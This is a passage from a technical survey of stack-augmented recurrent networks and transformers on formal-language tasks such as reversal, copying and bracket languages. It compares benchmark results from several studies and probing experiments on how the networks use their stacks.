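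Several stacks can make up for the lack of a tape, since two stacks are equivalent to a tape. Joulin and Mikolov's network had ten stacks. It learned to add binary numbers with a combined length below 20 digits and generalised to as many as 60, though some runs overfitted. Delétang and colleagues' network had one stack and scored 52.7% on addition. The two results are compatible because the failures in the table apply to networks with a single stack.

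### A change in how the network answers

Delétang and colleagues also ran the tasks with longer outputs in a second format. At each step, the network receives its own previous output symbol, as language models do, instead of a blank symbol.

Changing the format made almost no difference to the recurrent networks on reversal. The simple RNN scored 63.1%, the LSTM 59.4% and the Stack-RNN 100%, and the Stack-RNN's mean rose to 99.3%. But the transformer's score for outputting a string twice rose from 52.8% to 100%. In the second format, each symbol it needs is at a fixed distance from the corresponding output, and Delétang and colleagues think the transformer learned to align the two. Its score on sorting fell from 91.9% to 40.4%.

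A stack therefore keeps its advantage over a plain recurrent network on reversal when the format changes. Conclusions about what a transformer can do on longer inputs are less certain.

### Accepting and rejecting strings

Butoi and colleagues tested simple RNNs, LSTMs and transformers on recognition instead, and their results look very different. On marked reversal, the best simple RNN and the best LSTM each correctly classified about 95% of test strings, which had lengths of up to 500.

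Each of those figures is the best of 40 runs, selected using validation strings of up to 80 symbols. When the validation strings were no longer than the training strings, the mean over ten runs was 70% for the simple RNN (standard deviation 18 points) and 74% for the LSTM (17 points). Larger networks did not reliably do better.

A network without a stack may score 95% by doing something much simpler than recognising long reversals, because of the way Butoi and colleagues generate their negative examples. Half of the test strings are true reversals, about a quarter are random strings over 0, 1 and #, and the rest are true reversals with a few random edits.

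A finite automaton with a few states can apply a rule that accepts any string of odd length with exactly one #, regardless of the order of the 0s and 1s.

- It accepts every true reversal, because w#w^R always has odd length and one #.
- It rejects almost all the random strings. In a random string of 250 symbols, about 83 are #.
- It rejects most of the edited strings. Half of these have a single edit, which is equally likely to insert, delete or replace a symbol. An insertion or deletion makes the length even, and a replacement turns a 0 or 1 into # half the time. Only one single edit in six, the replacement of a 0 by a 1 or the reverse, gets past the rule.

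When a string has several edits, two changes in length can cancel, so the rule wrongly accepts more of these strings. Overall, it accepts about 20% of the edited strings, which make up a quarter of the test, so its accuracy is about 95%. A network that also counted the symbols on each side of the # would reject some more edited strings and reach about 96%.

Butoi and colleagues do not report these figures, which are calculated from the published sampling rules, but they closely match the scores. The simple RNN's best result on marked reversal was 94.8%, and the LSTM, which can count, reached 96.3% in one run. Strings in exact copying and the odd-and-even task also have two halves of equal length around a #, and the best scores on those tasks were nearly the same, between 94.6% and 96.4%. Copying needs a more powerful machine than reversal, so similar scores would be surprising if the networks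 were comparing the two halves.

Unmarked reversal has no # to check, but its strings always have even length. A rule that accepts every even-length string should get about 77% right. Butoi and colleagues trained simple RNNs and LSTMs in 16 configurations on this language, and in 12 of them the best run scored exactly 76.3%. So many separately trained networks are very unlikely to get the same score unless they learned the same rule. The highest score, 88.4% by an LSTM, also requires only a small fixed memory. A network that compared the first few symbols with the last few would reject nearly all the random strings and get close to 89%.

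On binary addition, Butoi and colleagues found that the simple RNN and the LSTM made errors only on strings with the correct format but an incorrect sum.

One LSTM, also trained to predict the next symbol, classified 99.2% of new marked-reversal strings correctly at lengths of up to 40. A format rule alone cannot produce a score that high, so the network must have been comparing the contents of the two halves. On the long test its score fell to 58.4%. A simple RNN trained the same way scored only 96.0% on the short strings but 94.8% on the long test. The LSTM had learned more of the task but generalised far worse, because the RNN relied more on the format rule, which needs no more memory for 500 symbols than for 40.

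The same point may also explain why the loss of Butoi and colleagues' networks usually stayed stable as strings got longer, whereas the accuracy of Delétang and colleagues' networks often collapsed. A network that has to output w^R must produce the right symbols, so learning only the format of w^R is not enough.

Recognition is not always easier, however. Take the regular language of binary strings whose first and last symbols agree. Delétang and colleagues' simple RNNs all solved the equivalent task perfectly. Butoi and colleagues' simple RNNs never scored above 52% when trained only to accept or reject strings, though some reached 100% when they also had to predict which symbols could come next. In both studies the network gives a single answer after reading the whole string, so the difference in results probably comes from other parts of the set-up. Butoi and colleagues used five layers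 instead of one, and a fixed set of 10,000 training strings instead of 128 million fresh ones.

Butoi and colleagues did not test any network with a stack, so their results don't show whether a stack would help with recognition. Any benefit would also be hard to see on their test set, because a perfect network would beat the format rule by only about five percentage points. A more sensitive test would use only negative examples with a single # and two halves of equal length. A network that used its stack correctly would reject all of these examples, which a network that checks only the format would accept.

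## Stacks that track several analyses at once

In unmarked reversal, nothing marks the middle, so a network with a single stack must switch from pushing to popping without a signal. The superposition stack averages over many possible sequences of actions, but it applies the same action weights to all of them at each step. The controller therefore cannot keep popping in the sequences that are past the middle while it keeps pushing in the others.

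In *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, DuSell and Chiang (2020) proposed a stack module that removes this restriction. The module simulates a nondeterministic pushdown automaton with its own states and stack, and the controller sets new weights for the automaton's moves at each input symbol.

### Weighted runs

A move takes the automaton from state q, with item x on top of the stack, to state r, and either pushes an item y, replaces x with y, or pops x. Replacing x with itself leaves the stack unchanged. At step t, the controller gives every possible move τ a weight Δ_t[τ]. With two states and three stack symbols, that makes 84 weights per step.

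A run π is a sequence of moves, one per input symbol, and its weight is the product of the weights of its moves:

ψ(π) = Δ_1[τ_1] · Δ_2[τ_2] · … · Δ_t[τ_t]

The stack reading has one entry for each combination of a state r and a top item y:

r_t[r, y] = (total weight of the runs that end in state r with y on top) / (total weight of all runs)

As with the older stacks, the controller receives this reading at the next step, and gradient descent can train the whole network.

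The string 0110 is an example of an input with competing runs. Suppose the automaton has two states, storing and matching. While storing, it can push the input symbol or, if that symbol equals the top item on the stack, pop the item and switch to matching. While matching, it can only pop, and only if the input symbol equals the top item. These moves have weight 1 and all others have weight 0.

| Symbol read | Stack of the run that is still storing (top at right) | Stack of the run that is matching |
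|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 1 | none |
| 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 1 1 0 | empty |

After the third symbol there are two stacks. The first belongs to a run that has not reached the middle, and the second to one that placed the middle after 01. The reading gives equal shares to "storing, with 1 on top" and "matching, with 0 on top". In the first case 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, and in the second the next symbol must be 0, so the network should predict 0 with probability 3/4. When the 0 arrives, the matching run empties its stack, so the string could end there. If a 1 had arrived instead, that run would have failed, and a new one would have placed the middle after 011.

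Predicting the next symbol requires the state as well as the top of the stack. A 0 on top predicts the next symbol only if the run is matching symbols, because while the run is storing them, the 0 is just the last input symbol. The 2020 version did not include the states in the stack reading, but DuSell later added them.

### Lang's algorithm

There are generally far too many runs to list. With two states and three stack symbols, each run can branch in up to 14 ways at every step, which allows about 7 × 10^45 runs after 40 symbols. DuSell and Chiang avoid listing them by using an algorithm Bernard Lang published in 1974.

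The algorithm stores all the stacks in one graph. Each node records a step, a state and a top item, and each edge adds one item to a stack, so the edges on a path from the root to a node give the contents of a stack from bottom to top. A push adds an edge from the current node to a new one. A pop goes back along the edge for the popped item, finds the item underneath, and adds an edge that puts this item on top at the current step.

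In the example, the third symbol leads to both a push and a pop. The push extends the path 0 1 to 0 1 1. The pop adds a second edge for the item 0, from the bottom of the stack to a new node, "step 3, matching, 0 on top". The old edges stay because the storing run still uses them.

This works because a stack item cannot change while other items are on top of it. The algorithm never has to copy a whole stack, and runs that reach the same node share everything that happens afterwards. It computes the weights by multiplying along each path and adding the results for alternative paths.

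Each edge connects two steps, so memory grows with the square of the input length. A pop combines two edges and involves three steps, so computing time grows with the cube. An input of 80 symbols has about 82,000 triples of steps, and one of 1,000 symbols has 166 million. The number of states and stack symbols further multiplies both memory and time. On marked reversal, DuSell measured about 51 seconds per pass through the training data for an LSTM, 169 for a superposition stack and about 1,000 for a nondeterministic stack, even though only the nondeterministic stack ran on graphics processors.

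### What the module can represent

*The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* proves that a network with this module can recognise every context-free language in one step per symbol plus one for the end of the string. The proof first shows that the three kinds of move are enough. Some automata need to replace the top item and push others on top of it in a single step. The proof rewrites the grammar so that most rules produce two input symbols before any variables, which gives the automaton two steps for that work. It then enlarges the stack alphabet so that one symbol can stand for several old ones.

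The second part turns the automaton into a network. The controller gives weight 1 to the moves that the automaton allows for the current symbol and 0 to all others. At the end, the reading gives the share of runs that finished in an accepting state with only the bottom marker left. The string belongs to the language exactly when that share is above zero.

The same method extends to strings that must belong to several context-free languages at once. The module runs one automaton for each language as separate branches, and the controller accepts only if every automaton has a successful run. An ordinary pushdown automaton cannot do this, because it accepts if any one branch succeeds. The network can therefore recognise some languages that are not context-free, such as strings of a's, then b's, then c's, in equal numbers.

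These proofs allow infinite parameters because the controller computes its weights with an exponential function, which never gives exactly zero with finite ones. The network also needs enough precision to distinguish a zero share of successful runs from a very small one, and in a highly ambiguous language that share can shrink exponentially with length. This is not a serious problem for unmarked reversal, where at most 251 runs remain after 500 symbols, so a successful run has a share of at least 1/251.

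### Why it might be easier to train

DuSell and Chiang also expected the module to help with languages that need no guessing. To predict a symbol in the second half of a marked reversal, the network must have pushed the right item long before and then popped everything above it. If the network keeps only one version of the stack, training can adjust its actions based only on the stack they produced. The module keeps all runs, so a successful sequence of actions always has some weight, which training can increase.

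DuSell quantifies this for the runs that end with the required item on top. If the weight of one earlier move rises by 1%, the total weight of these runs rises by 1% times the share of that weight from runs that used the move. This share is above zero for every move that can contribute to a correct reading, so each such move receives some gradient.

The older superposition stack also gives every action some weight, through its softmax. DuSell shows that it is a special case of a nondeterministic stack, with one state, one stack symbol and a vector attached to each item. If the nondeterministic stack is easier to train, part of the reason must be its additional states and symbols, which let different runs act differently.

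In the 2020 version, the gradient was never zero but could still be too small to be useful. The weights of the moves available from each state and top item had to add up to 1, so a run's weight was a product of numbers below 1 and shrank with every move. DuSell's revised version lets the weights take any positive value and normalises only the reading, so one heavily weighted move can raise the weight of an entire run.

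DuSell compared the two kinds of weights during the first 30 passes through the training data for marked reversal. With normalised weights, the network first learned the correct actions next to the marker and then slowly learned them farther out, whereas with unrestricted weights it learned them at all positions almost immediately. The comparison follows a single string, but it fits the explanation well.

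### Five context-free languages

The 2020 experiments and the later ones with the revised version used the same five languages. Three of them are marked reversal, unmarked reversal and the Dyck language with two kinds of bracket. The fourth, padded reversal, consists of strings such as 01 000000 10 (without the spaces), with a run of equal symbols in the middle. Every point inside the run looks like a possible centre, so the network must track more candidates.

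The fifth is Sheila Greibach's "hardest context-free language" of 1973. Each string in it contains a correctly nested bracket string hidden among decoys. In a simplified form, a first group might contain the pieces )(, ([ and ]], and a second group ((, ]) and [. The only way to get a correctly nested string by taking one piece from each group is to choose ([ and ]), which gives ([]). A machine that reads from left to right cannot confirm its choices until the end. Greibach proved that an efficient parser for this language could be adapted to parse any context-free language efficiently.

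DuSell and Chiang trained networks to predict the next symbol in 10,000 strings of 40 to 80 symbols. They tested the networks on 100 strings of each length from 40 to 100 symbols. An LSTM with 20 hidden units controlled each stack. They chose this size because such an LSTM could not completely solve marked reversal on its own.

The score is the average loss per symbol above the lowest possible loss, in nats, so a perfect network scores zero. A network that guessed the whole second half of a reversal at random would score about 0.34.

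| Language | First version (2020), compared with the older stacks | Revised version, compared with the older stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked reversal | Lower loss, more reliable training | All close to the optimum |
| Unmarked reversal | Lower loss | Lower loss |
| Padded reversal | Higher loss than the superposition stack | Lower loss |
| Dyck | All close to the optimum | All close to the optimum |
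| Hardest context-free language | Lower loss | Lower loss |

These comparisons are for strings of 40 to 80 symbols. The revised version came within 0.05 nats of the optimum on all five languages. On a reversal, a gap of 0.05 nats would mean guessing about 15% of the second half, so the network had learned most of the task, though not necessarily all of it.

The advantage on the three ambiguous languages supports the claim about expressive power. But the first version lost its advantage on unmarked reversal, and fell behind both older stacks, when DuSell also required the networks to predict the end of the string. The revised version needed both of its changes to succeed, since unrestricted weights helped training find a solution and the states gave the controller the information to use it.

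Marked reversal supports the claim about training, because every stack in the comparison can represent the solution. In the 2020 experiments, the nondeterministic stack reached a lower average loss over five runs than the others, and in fewer updates. The later comparison includes only the best of five runs, so it doesn't show whether the older stacks had become equally reliable. DuSell noticed in many experiments that the LSTM controller relied on its own memory and never learned to use the stack, especially when the learning rate was badly chosen.

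The first version's loss on marked reversal rose sharply for strings longer than 80 symbols and varied widely between runs, although it had varied very little at the training lengths. This version also did slightly worse than the older stacks on long strings from the Dyck language and the hardest context-free language. The revised version also generalised poorly on marked reversal, even though the longest test strings were only a quarter longer than the longest training strings.

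DuSell points out that a network with a perfect grasp of the training distribution would assign zero probability to any string longer than 80 symbols, so its loss on those strings would be infinite. The test measures which rule a network tends to adopt when the training data are consistent with more than one. DuSell suspects that the controller counts symbols and adjusts the action weights to the current position. This would help at the training lengths because the experimenters chose all lengths from 40 to 80 equally often, a pattern that the grammar alone does not produce. But nothing in training would keep the adjustments correct at longer lengths.

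### Copying with a nondeterministic stack

No pushdown automaton can recognise exact copying, w#w, but *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* reports that a network with a nondeterministic stack learned it at lengths of 40 to 80. The controller receives the combined results of the branches and can use them to set the next weights, so it can operate separate branches as if they were separate stacks.

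The comparison included a network with three superposition stacks. Both this network and the nondeterministic network learned w#w^R#w, where the middle part gives time to move symbols from one stack to another. Only the nondeterministic network learned w#w, which allows no extra time. A machine with three stacks can copy w without a pause if it begins to reverse the first half while still reading the second, but this requires guessing where the middle of w will be, which a deterministic machine cannot do.

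No network learned ww, where the boundary between the copies is also unmarked. Each of these results is the best of ten runs. On w#w^R#w, the nondeterministic stack again generalised less well to longer strings than the three superposition stacks did.

### Two hundred symbols and three stack symbols

The computational demands of Lang's algorithm keep the stack alphabet small. This should severely limit how much the stack can store, since a symbol from an alphabet of 200 carries about 7.6 bits and one of three stack symbols carries at most 1.6. An ordinary pushdown automaton with three stack symbols and one move per input symbol cannot store a long string over 200 symbols, because it has too few possible stack contents.

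DuSell tested several stacks with input alphabets of 2 to 200 symbols, using ten runs for each size. On marked reversal, a nondeterministic stack with two states and three stack symbols did better on large alphabets than all the others, including a superposition stack that stored vectors of three numbers. In its best runs, it reached the optimum at every alphabet size. A nondeterministic stack with only one state did poorly on large alphabets.

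The network stored each symbol's type in the stack's weights. With two states and three stack symbols, a stack reading consists of six numbers. DuSell found that the readings from a network trained on 40 symbol types formed 40 clusters, one for each type. The push weights help explain this capacity. Each step has 36 of them, one for each combination of old state, old top item, new state and new item. Lang's algorithm keeps these weights for later use, so a pushed item can in effect carry a vector of 36 numbers.

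DuSell also built a version in which every stack item carries a vector as well as a symbol. The computing resources it needs grow only linearly with the size of the vector. This version did best on the Dyck language with many kinds of bracket, where the superposition stack also did better than a nondeterministic stack without vectors.

On unmarked reversal with large alphabets, no model did substantially better than the plain LSTM, apart from one good result for the two-state, three-symbol stack with an alphabet of 40 symbols. DuSell's explanation is that the automaton can choose its moves based on the discrete symbol on top of the stack but not on the vector attached to it. With at most three discrete symbols, it cannot directly check whether the input matches the top item, and so cannot use that check to rule out wrong guesses about the middle.

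Ambiguity is unlikely to be the main obstacle here. In a random string of 30 symbols from an alphabet of 200, the chance that at least one pair of neighbours is equal is about 14%. An ordinary stack that started popping at the first repeated symbol would therefore find the middle of about six strings in seven. Learning to detect when two symbols from such a large alphabet are the same may be harder.

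All the alphabet results come from strings of the same lengths as those used in training, so they concern how much the stack can hold, not whether the networks generalise to longer inputs.

### The stack inside a transformer

For each position, a transformer's attention layers compute a weighted average of vectors from other positions. A stack reading is also a weighted average of earlier vectors, those that different runs have left on top. DuSell therefore replaced the attention step in the middle layer of a five-layer transformer with a stack and repeated the tests on the five context-free languages.

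The transformer with a nondeterministic stack did better than a plain transformer on all five languages. It also did better than the recurrent network with a nondeterministic stack on the hardest context-free language, but worse on unmarked reversal.

The plain transformer and the transformer with a superposition stack failed badly on strings longer than 80 symbols in every language except Dyck. The transformer with a nondeterministic stack did not fail this badly, although its loss generally rose faster above 80 symbols. It generalised less well than its recurrent counterpart on marked and padded reversal. Some of its results for long strings are missing because the computation ran out of memory.

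### A score of 62% on reversal

Delétang and colleagues also tested a nondeterministic stack in their benchmark, with very different results. On reversal, its best run got 62.4% of the symbols right, compared with 100% for the superposition stack and 62.0% for a simple RNN without a stack. The mean over ten starting points was 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so no run came close to solving the task. As with the simple RNN, the best score is consistent with a network that recalls about 45 symbols, slightly more than the training length, and guesses the rest.

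It also scored 35.8% on nested arithmetic, where the superposition stack reached 96.1%, and 51.0% on outputting a string twice. In principle it should have been at least as capable as the superposition stack on the first two tasks. The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | DuSell, marked reversal | Delétang and colleagues, reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | LSTM with 20 units | Simple RNN with 256 units |
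| Action weights | Normalised at first, later unrestricted | Normalised |
| Training lengths | 40–80 symbols, including both halves | 1–40 symbols in the string to be reversed |
| Training data | 10,000 fixed strings | New strings at every step |
| Batch size | 10 | 16 |
| Longest test | 100 symbols, including both halves | 500 symbols in the string to be reversed |
| Score | Loss above the optimum | Share of correct symbols |

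The normalised weights are a plausible cause, because they make long sequences of actions slow to learn. Delétang and colleagues used them because their software lacked an operation that unrestricted weights require. But normalised weights can't be the whole explanation, since DuSell's network with unrestricted weights also generalised poorly on marked reversal. Delétang and colleagues also suggest that the large number of possible actions made training difficult.

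Batch size probably matters less. Delétang and colleagues reduced it from 128 to 16 because the table of weights would otherwise have needed about 33.5 gigabytes. The nondeterministic stack therefore trained on an eighth as many examples as the other networks in the benchmark, but still on 16 million. DuSell's networks trained on at most two million, counting repetitions, in even smaller batches.

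The size of the controller may have mattered more. DuSell made it too small to solve the task alone, while Delétang and colleagues' simple RNN could apparently reverse 40 symbols without a stack, so it had little need for one on their training data. Yet the same controller usually did learn to use a superposition stack. Plausibly, both factors contributed, because the controller's own memory was an easy solution and the nondeterministic stack was a slow one.

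Much of the conflict disappears when results at the training lengths are separated from results at longer lengths. DuSell's good results are for the training lengths, and Delétang and colleagues report that all their architectures were nearly optimal in training. Beyond those lengths, both found that the nondeterministic stack failed on reversal. The failure is much more visible in the longer test, which goes to 12.5 times the maximum training length instead of 1.25 times.

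The nondeterministic stack also did unexpectedly well on the benchmark task of finding the hidden symbol in a doubled string. Its best score was 100%, compared with 55.2% for the superposition stack. The network still solved the task when Delétang and colleagues reduced its stack to a single cell, and they conjecture that it used a mixture of values in that cell as extra memory.

A simpler possibility is that the models track parity. Every symbol in a doubled binary string occurs an even number of times, so the hidden symbol is the one whose visible count is odd. In ab_aba, for instance, there are three a's and two b's, so the missing symbol is an a. A two-state automaton can track this, which would explain why the stack size made no difference. The Tape-RNN's perfect score on this task is therefore no evidence that a tape is necessary, unlike its scores on copying and addition.

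DuSell accepts that the generalisation problem is real and suggests that regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, may be necessary. DuSell also proposes three changes to the design, based on the network constructed in the proof:

- adding layers between the stack reading and the controller;
- using the new reading directly for the next prediction, which removes the one-step lag;
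- leaving the reading unnormalised.

In preliminary experiments, the first two solved the problem on some tasks, including w#w^R#w. The third made training unstable.

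## What trained networks do with their stacks

A network may answer correctly without using its stack if its controller has its own memory. An external stack is easier to inspect than a hidden state, because the controller gives explicit weights to pushing and popping at every step. Researchers can plot these weights beside the input and compare them with the moves of a pushdown automaton. Such a plot shows what one trained network did on one string, but not whether the answer depended on what the network read from the stack.

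### Pushing, popping and counting

Delétang and colleagues plotted the actions of simple RNNs with a superposition stack. On a new reversal string of 100 symbols, the network pushed at every symbol until the first blank and then popped until the end, as a pushdown automaton would. They also projected the controller's hidden states onto the two directions in which they varied most. The states formed clusters that depended only on the latest input symbol. This suggests that the controller kept little of the earlier string and that the string was stored on the stack. However, the projection discards every other direction, so it could miss weaker traces of earlier symbols.

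On nested arithmetic, the network used the stack only at brackets. It pushed its result so far when a bracket opened and popped it when the bracket closed, as the task requires.

The network never pushed on parity (whether a symbol occurs an even number of times), a task that needs no stack. It used only no-ops and pops, which have no effect on an empty stack. Its hidden states looked like those of a simple RNN without a stack, which formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current answer and the latest symbol.

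On sorting, which needs five counters, the network mixed stack actions. While reading, it split the weight between push and no-op, which Delétang and colleagues interpret as adding updated counts while keeping the old ones. While writing the sorted string, it mixed pop and no-op to count down. It switched mainly to no-op at the highest digit, because the rest of the output is that digit repeated. An exact stack cannot mix actions, so rounding the actions after training would probably break this method.

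### When the controller has a memory of its own

Hao and colleagues compared two controllers for a stratification stack. One was a single linear layer without any memory, so the stack was the only place where it could store anything. The other was an LSTM with ten hidden units. They trained each network on 800 strings, repeated every experiment ten times, and tested the networks on strings roughly twice as long. There were six tasks:

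- reversing a binary string;
- reporting after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is odd (cumulative XOR);
- the same task, but leaving out the latest symbol (delayed XOR);
- predicting the closing brackets in nested strings with two kinds of bracket;
- evaluating Boolean formulas in which each operator follows its arguments;
- choosing "has" or "have" after phrases such as "the lobsters that the lobster has devoured".

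The table covers the four tasks on which both controllers were compared with an LSTM that had no stack. It gives the median accuracy on the longer strings, with the range over ten runs in brackets.

| Network | Reversal | Closing brackets | Boolean formulas | "Has" or "have" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear controller with stack | 100% (49.3–100) | 80.3% (59.9–83.2) | 91.2% (87.8–96.2) | 68.8% (51.8–85.8) |
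| LSTM controller with stack | 71.0% (67.2–73.7) | 86.8% (85.8–88.9) | 97.7% (96.8–98.4) | 88.8% (82.4–91.2) |
| LSTM without a stack | 68.6% (64.8–73.3) | 85.8% (83.5–88.0) | 97.6% (95.3–98.4) | 88.2% (83.7–90.6) |

Adding a stack to the LSTM made almost no difference on any of the four tasks. The stack network with a linear controller learned to reverse strings perfectly in at least half of its runs, but its worst run did no better than guessing, even at the training lengths. The worst LSTM without a stack got 83.0% at those lengths. In this sense, Hao and colleagues found stack networks less reliable to train.

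The plots for reversal explain the difference between the controllers. The linear controller pushed a copy of the input and then popped it. In a variant with four input symbols, only two of which belonged in the output, it pushed just those two, which is good evidence that it was using the stack to store the symbols it would need later. The LSTM controller pushed and popped at much the same rate throughout the string, so it was probably relying on its hidden state.

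Gradient descent can fail to teach an LSTM to use the stack even when the LSTM's own memory is too small for the training strings. On reversal, the LSTM controller reached a median of only 89.3% at the training lengths, where the linear controller reached 100%, so using the stack would have helped it even in training.

On the bracket task, the linear controller pushed but never popped. It used the top of the stack as an ordinary memory that each push overwrites. A network with no memory can get 71.9% on the training strings, because 43.8% of opening brackets close immediately and guessing gets half of the rest. A network can improve on this by reading one stored item, without learning the full procedure.

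DuSell's stack networks did learn brackets well, and they beat a plain LSTM. Their results may differ from Hao and colleagues' because of the training strings. Hao and colleagues used bracket strings of at most 20 symbols, and their plain LSTM predicted every closing bracket correctly at those lengths, so adding a stack could not improve the predictions. DuSell trained on strings of 40 to 80 symbols. DuSell suggests that brackets are an easy case for a stack because using it helps at many points in the same string.

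The networks had little reason to use a stack on the formulas either. On average, three quarters of the values in a formula need little or no context. Hao and colleagues conclude that few training examples require full use of the stack. Using ordinary memory slightly better lowers the error at once, whereas a stack strategy may not help until the network coordinates its pushes and pops.

On the XOR tasks, networks used the stack as ordinary memory, which is a sensible solution there. A single linear layer cannot compute XOR, and the linear controller stayed close to guessing on the cumulative task. When the latest symbol is left out of the XOR, the network has a second step to compute the answer, which acts as a second layer, and all ten networks solved this version. Each time they read a 1, they pushed one of two vectors, depending on whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. With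 an input queue, which lets a network pause its input, the linear controller learned to create this delay itself and reached a median of 96.0% on the longer cumulative strings. But the same queue lowered the median on reversal from 100% to 60.4%.

### How the actions develop

DuSell plotted the actions of nondeterministic stacks with normalised and unrestricted weights as they learned marked reversal, and some actions did not develop as expected. The network with normalised weights never became as confident about pushing the first five symbols as about pushing the others. DuSell suggests that the controller may have memorised those five and kept track of its position to know when to start using the stack. If so, the network used position to divide the string between the controller's memory and the stack. Such a network could score well at the training lengths and fail on longer strings, even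 though its plot looks almost like that of a pushdown automaton.

At the marker, both networks also gave little weight to replacing the top item, the action DuSell had defined as correct. This had no apparent effect on their predictions. Several sequences of actions can solve the same task, so an unexpected action in a plot is not necessarily an error.

DuSell's stack readings give some evidence of how a network encodes the items it stores, which plots of actions do not show. The readings formed one cluster for each of 40 symbol types. The exceptions came from the first and last steps of the second half, where the reading seemed not to matter. At the first step, the controller needs only the symbol it read just before the marker, which it could easily have kept in its hidden state.

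The clusters show that the readings contained the information the network needed. The controller probably used it, since a plain LSTM of the same size scored much worse, but the clusters alone do not prove this. A direct test would be to swap one stored item for another partway through a string and check whether the output changed to match.

### Is an LSTM the wrong controller?

Delétang and colleagues hypothesize that the trouble with LSTM controllers comes from their ability to count. A pushdown automaton has only finitely many combinations of state, input symbol and top stack item, so short training strings can cover all of them.

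If the controller is an LSTM, a long string may drive a memory cell to a value it never reached in training, even when the item on top of the stack is one that appeared there in training. The network has not learned which action to take for that combination.

The table gives the mean scores over ten starting points on strings of 41 to 500 symbols.

| Task | Simple RNN with stack | LSTM with stack | LSTM without a stack |
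|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 96.2% | 94.0% | 59.5% |
| Carry out pushes and pops on a given stack | 93.8% | 66.2% | 58.1% |
| Nested arithmetic | 75.8% | 51.2% | 53.1% |
| Track a position on a cycle | 96.8% | 77.7% | 90.0% |
| Sort digits | 56.6% | 81.7% | 79.4% |

The cycle task supports the hypothesis. It needs only five states and no stack, and a simple RNN without a stack solved it in every run, while both kinds of LSTM were less reliable. Sorting is the opposite case because it requires counting. Parity fits the hypothesis less well. It also needs only a finite set of states, but the plain LSTM was perfect in every run and the simple RNN averaged 95.5%.

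The results for nested arithmetic and the push-and-pop task could equally mean that the LSTM never learned to use the stack, as in Hao and colleagues' experiments. On nested arithmetic, the LSTM did about as well with a stack as without one. On the push-and-pop task, the best run with a stack was perfect. The mean of 66.2% and standard deviation of 17.4 points are close to what two perfect runs and eight runs at the level of a plain LSTM would give. Scores between these two levels would be more likely if most runs had learned to use the stack and then gone wrong on unfamiliar cell values.

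The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the controller does not use the stack, a smaller controller or harder training strings might help. If its counters are the problem, it needs a state that cannot grow, as in a simple RNN. Plots of the pushes and pops in the failed runs could help distinguish between the two explanations.

### A state space model that has to undo

Networks without an external stack have no pushes or pops to plot, so researchers must infer from their behaviour or internal values whether they have learned an equivalent. Hongxu Zhou's UNDO Flip-Flop task, in which each write pushes a bit and each undo removes one, tests this through behaviour. A two-layer Mamba-2 model did well at the training lengths but failed after eleven writes and ten undos. The one-layer model was weaker, falling from 95.95% at the training lengths to 79.10% on longer sequences. It had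 kept 96.25% without the undo instruction.

Zhou then examined the 552 test sequences that the two-layer model had answered correctly. In one test, the model had lost access to the older bits beneath the top of the stack in 2.17% of the sequences. In the other, Zhou changed bits that an undo had already removed. This would make no difference with a real stack, but it affected the model in 38.04% of the sequences. Zhou takes the second result as a sign that the model was using the shortcut described earlier, flipping the current bit at each undo.

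The result shows that the model often failed to discard what it should have. It is weaker evidence for flipping specifically, because any method that still depends on removed bits would react the same way. About 60% of the correct answers showed neither problem, so it is unclear how the model reached them.

The test with ten undos is also further from the training data than its length suggests, because 80% of training instructions were to ignore a step and only 5% were undos. At that rate, the chance of ten instructions in a row all being undos is about one in ten trillion. The model had seen sequences of this length but practically never a rollback this deep, so the test measures generalisation to greater depth. Zhou notes that more frequent undos might discourage the shortcut but could also make training unstable. The experiment did not include a transformer for comparison, so the shortcut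 may not be specific to state space models.

### Reading stack depth from a transformer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's internal values. If it succeeds on new inputs, those values contain information about the property, though the network may not use it.

Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on the Dyck language with one kind of bracket and on mixtures of two, four or six such languages. In a mixture, each kind of bracket must be balanced on its own, but different kinds may cross, so ([)] is allowed. The transformers learned to predict which symbols could come next in strings of 2 to 50 symbols. Probes then had to give the current depth (the number of open brackets) of one kind of bracket from the transformer's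 final vector at each position.

A powerful probe might memorise its training data, so Tiwari and colleagues also trained control probes on randomised depths. Linear probes scored higher on the real depths than on the randomised ones, by 48.8 percentage points with one kind of bracket and by 85.8 points for one of the depths in the mixture of six, according to the figures in Singh (2026), *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*. Tiwari and colleagues think the mixtures were easier to probe because each depth changes less often. They also built a transformer from a known program for balanced brackets, without training it, and confirmed that their probes could recover the depth from it.

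These languages cannot show whether the transformers use a stack rather than counters, though both titles use the word "stack". With one kind of bracket, a stack works only as a counter. The mixtures require several counters, but not a memory of the order in which different kinds of bracket opened. The experiments are therefore evidence of counting, and the results would have been the same if the transformers could not remember any order at all.

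Depth may also be only a small part of what a transformer represents. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found that, on bracket strings, the number of open brackets explained at most 42% of the variation in a transformer's internal vectors, while the full sequence of brackets so far explained about 97%. The transformer had not compressed the string into a count, though a probe might well have been able to read the count from its vectors.

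### Removing what a probe finds

Researchers can test whether a network uses some piece of information by removing it and seeing whether the output changes. Singh did this with the mixtures, finding the single direction to which each depth probe was most sensitive and removing it from the transformer's final vectors. The share of strings that the transformer predicted without error fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

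The change came after the transformer had computed its vectors, so it affected only the last step, which turns those vectors into predictions. The experiment therefore shows that this step relies on something along the depth direction, but it doesn't show how the transformer works out the depth. The last step may not need the exact depth for each kind of bracket, only whether it is zero, because a closing bracket is allowed whenever at least one bracket of its kind is open.

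Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, reached nearly the opposite result with a language in which order matters. They trained two-layer transformers on correctly nested strings with 20 to 40 kinds of bracket. Probes partly recovered the depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values in the basic version of the task. But on the harder versions, removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy.

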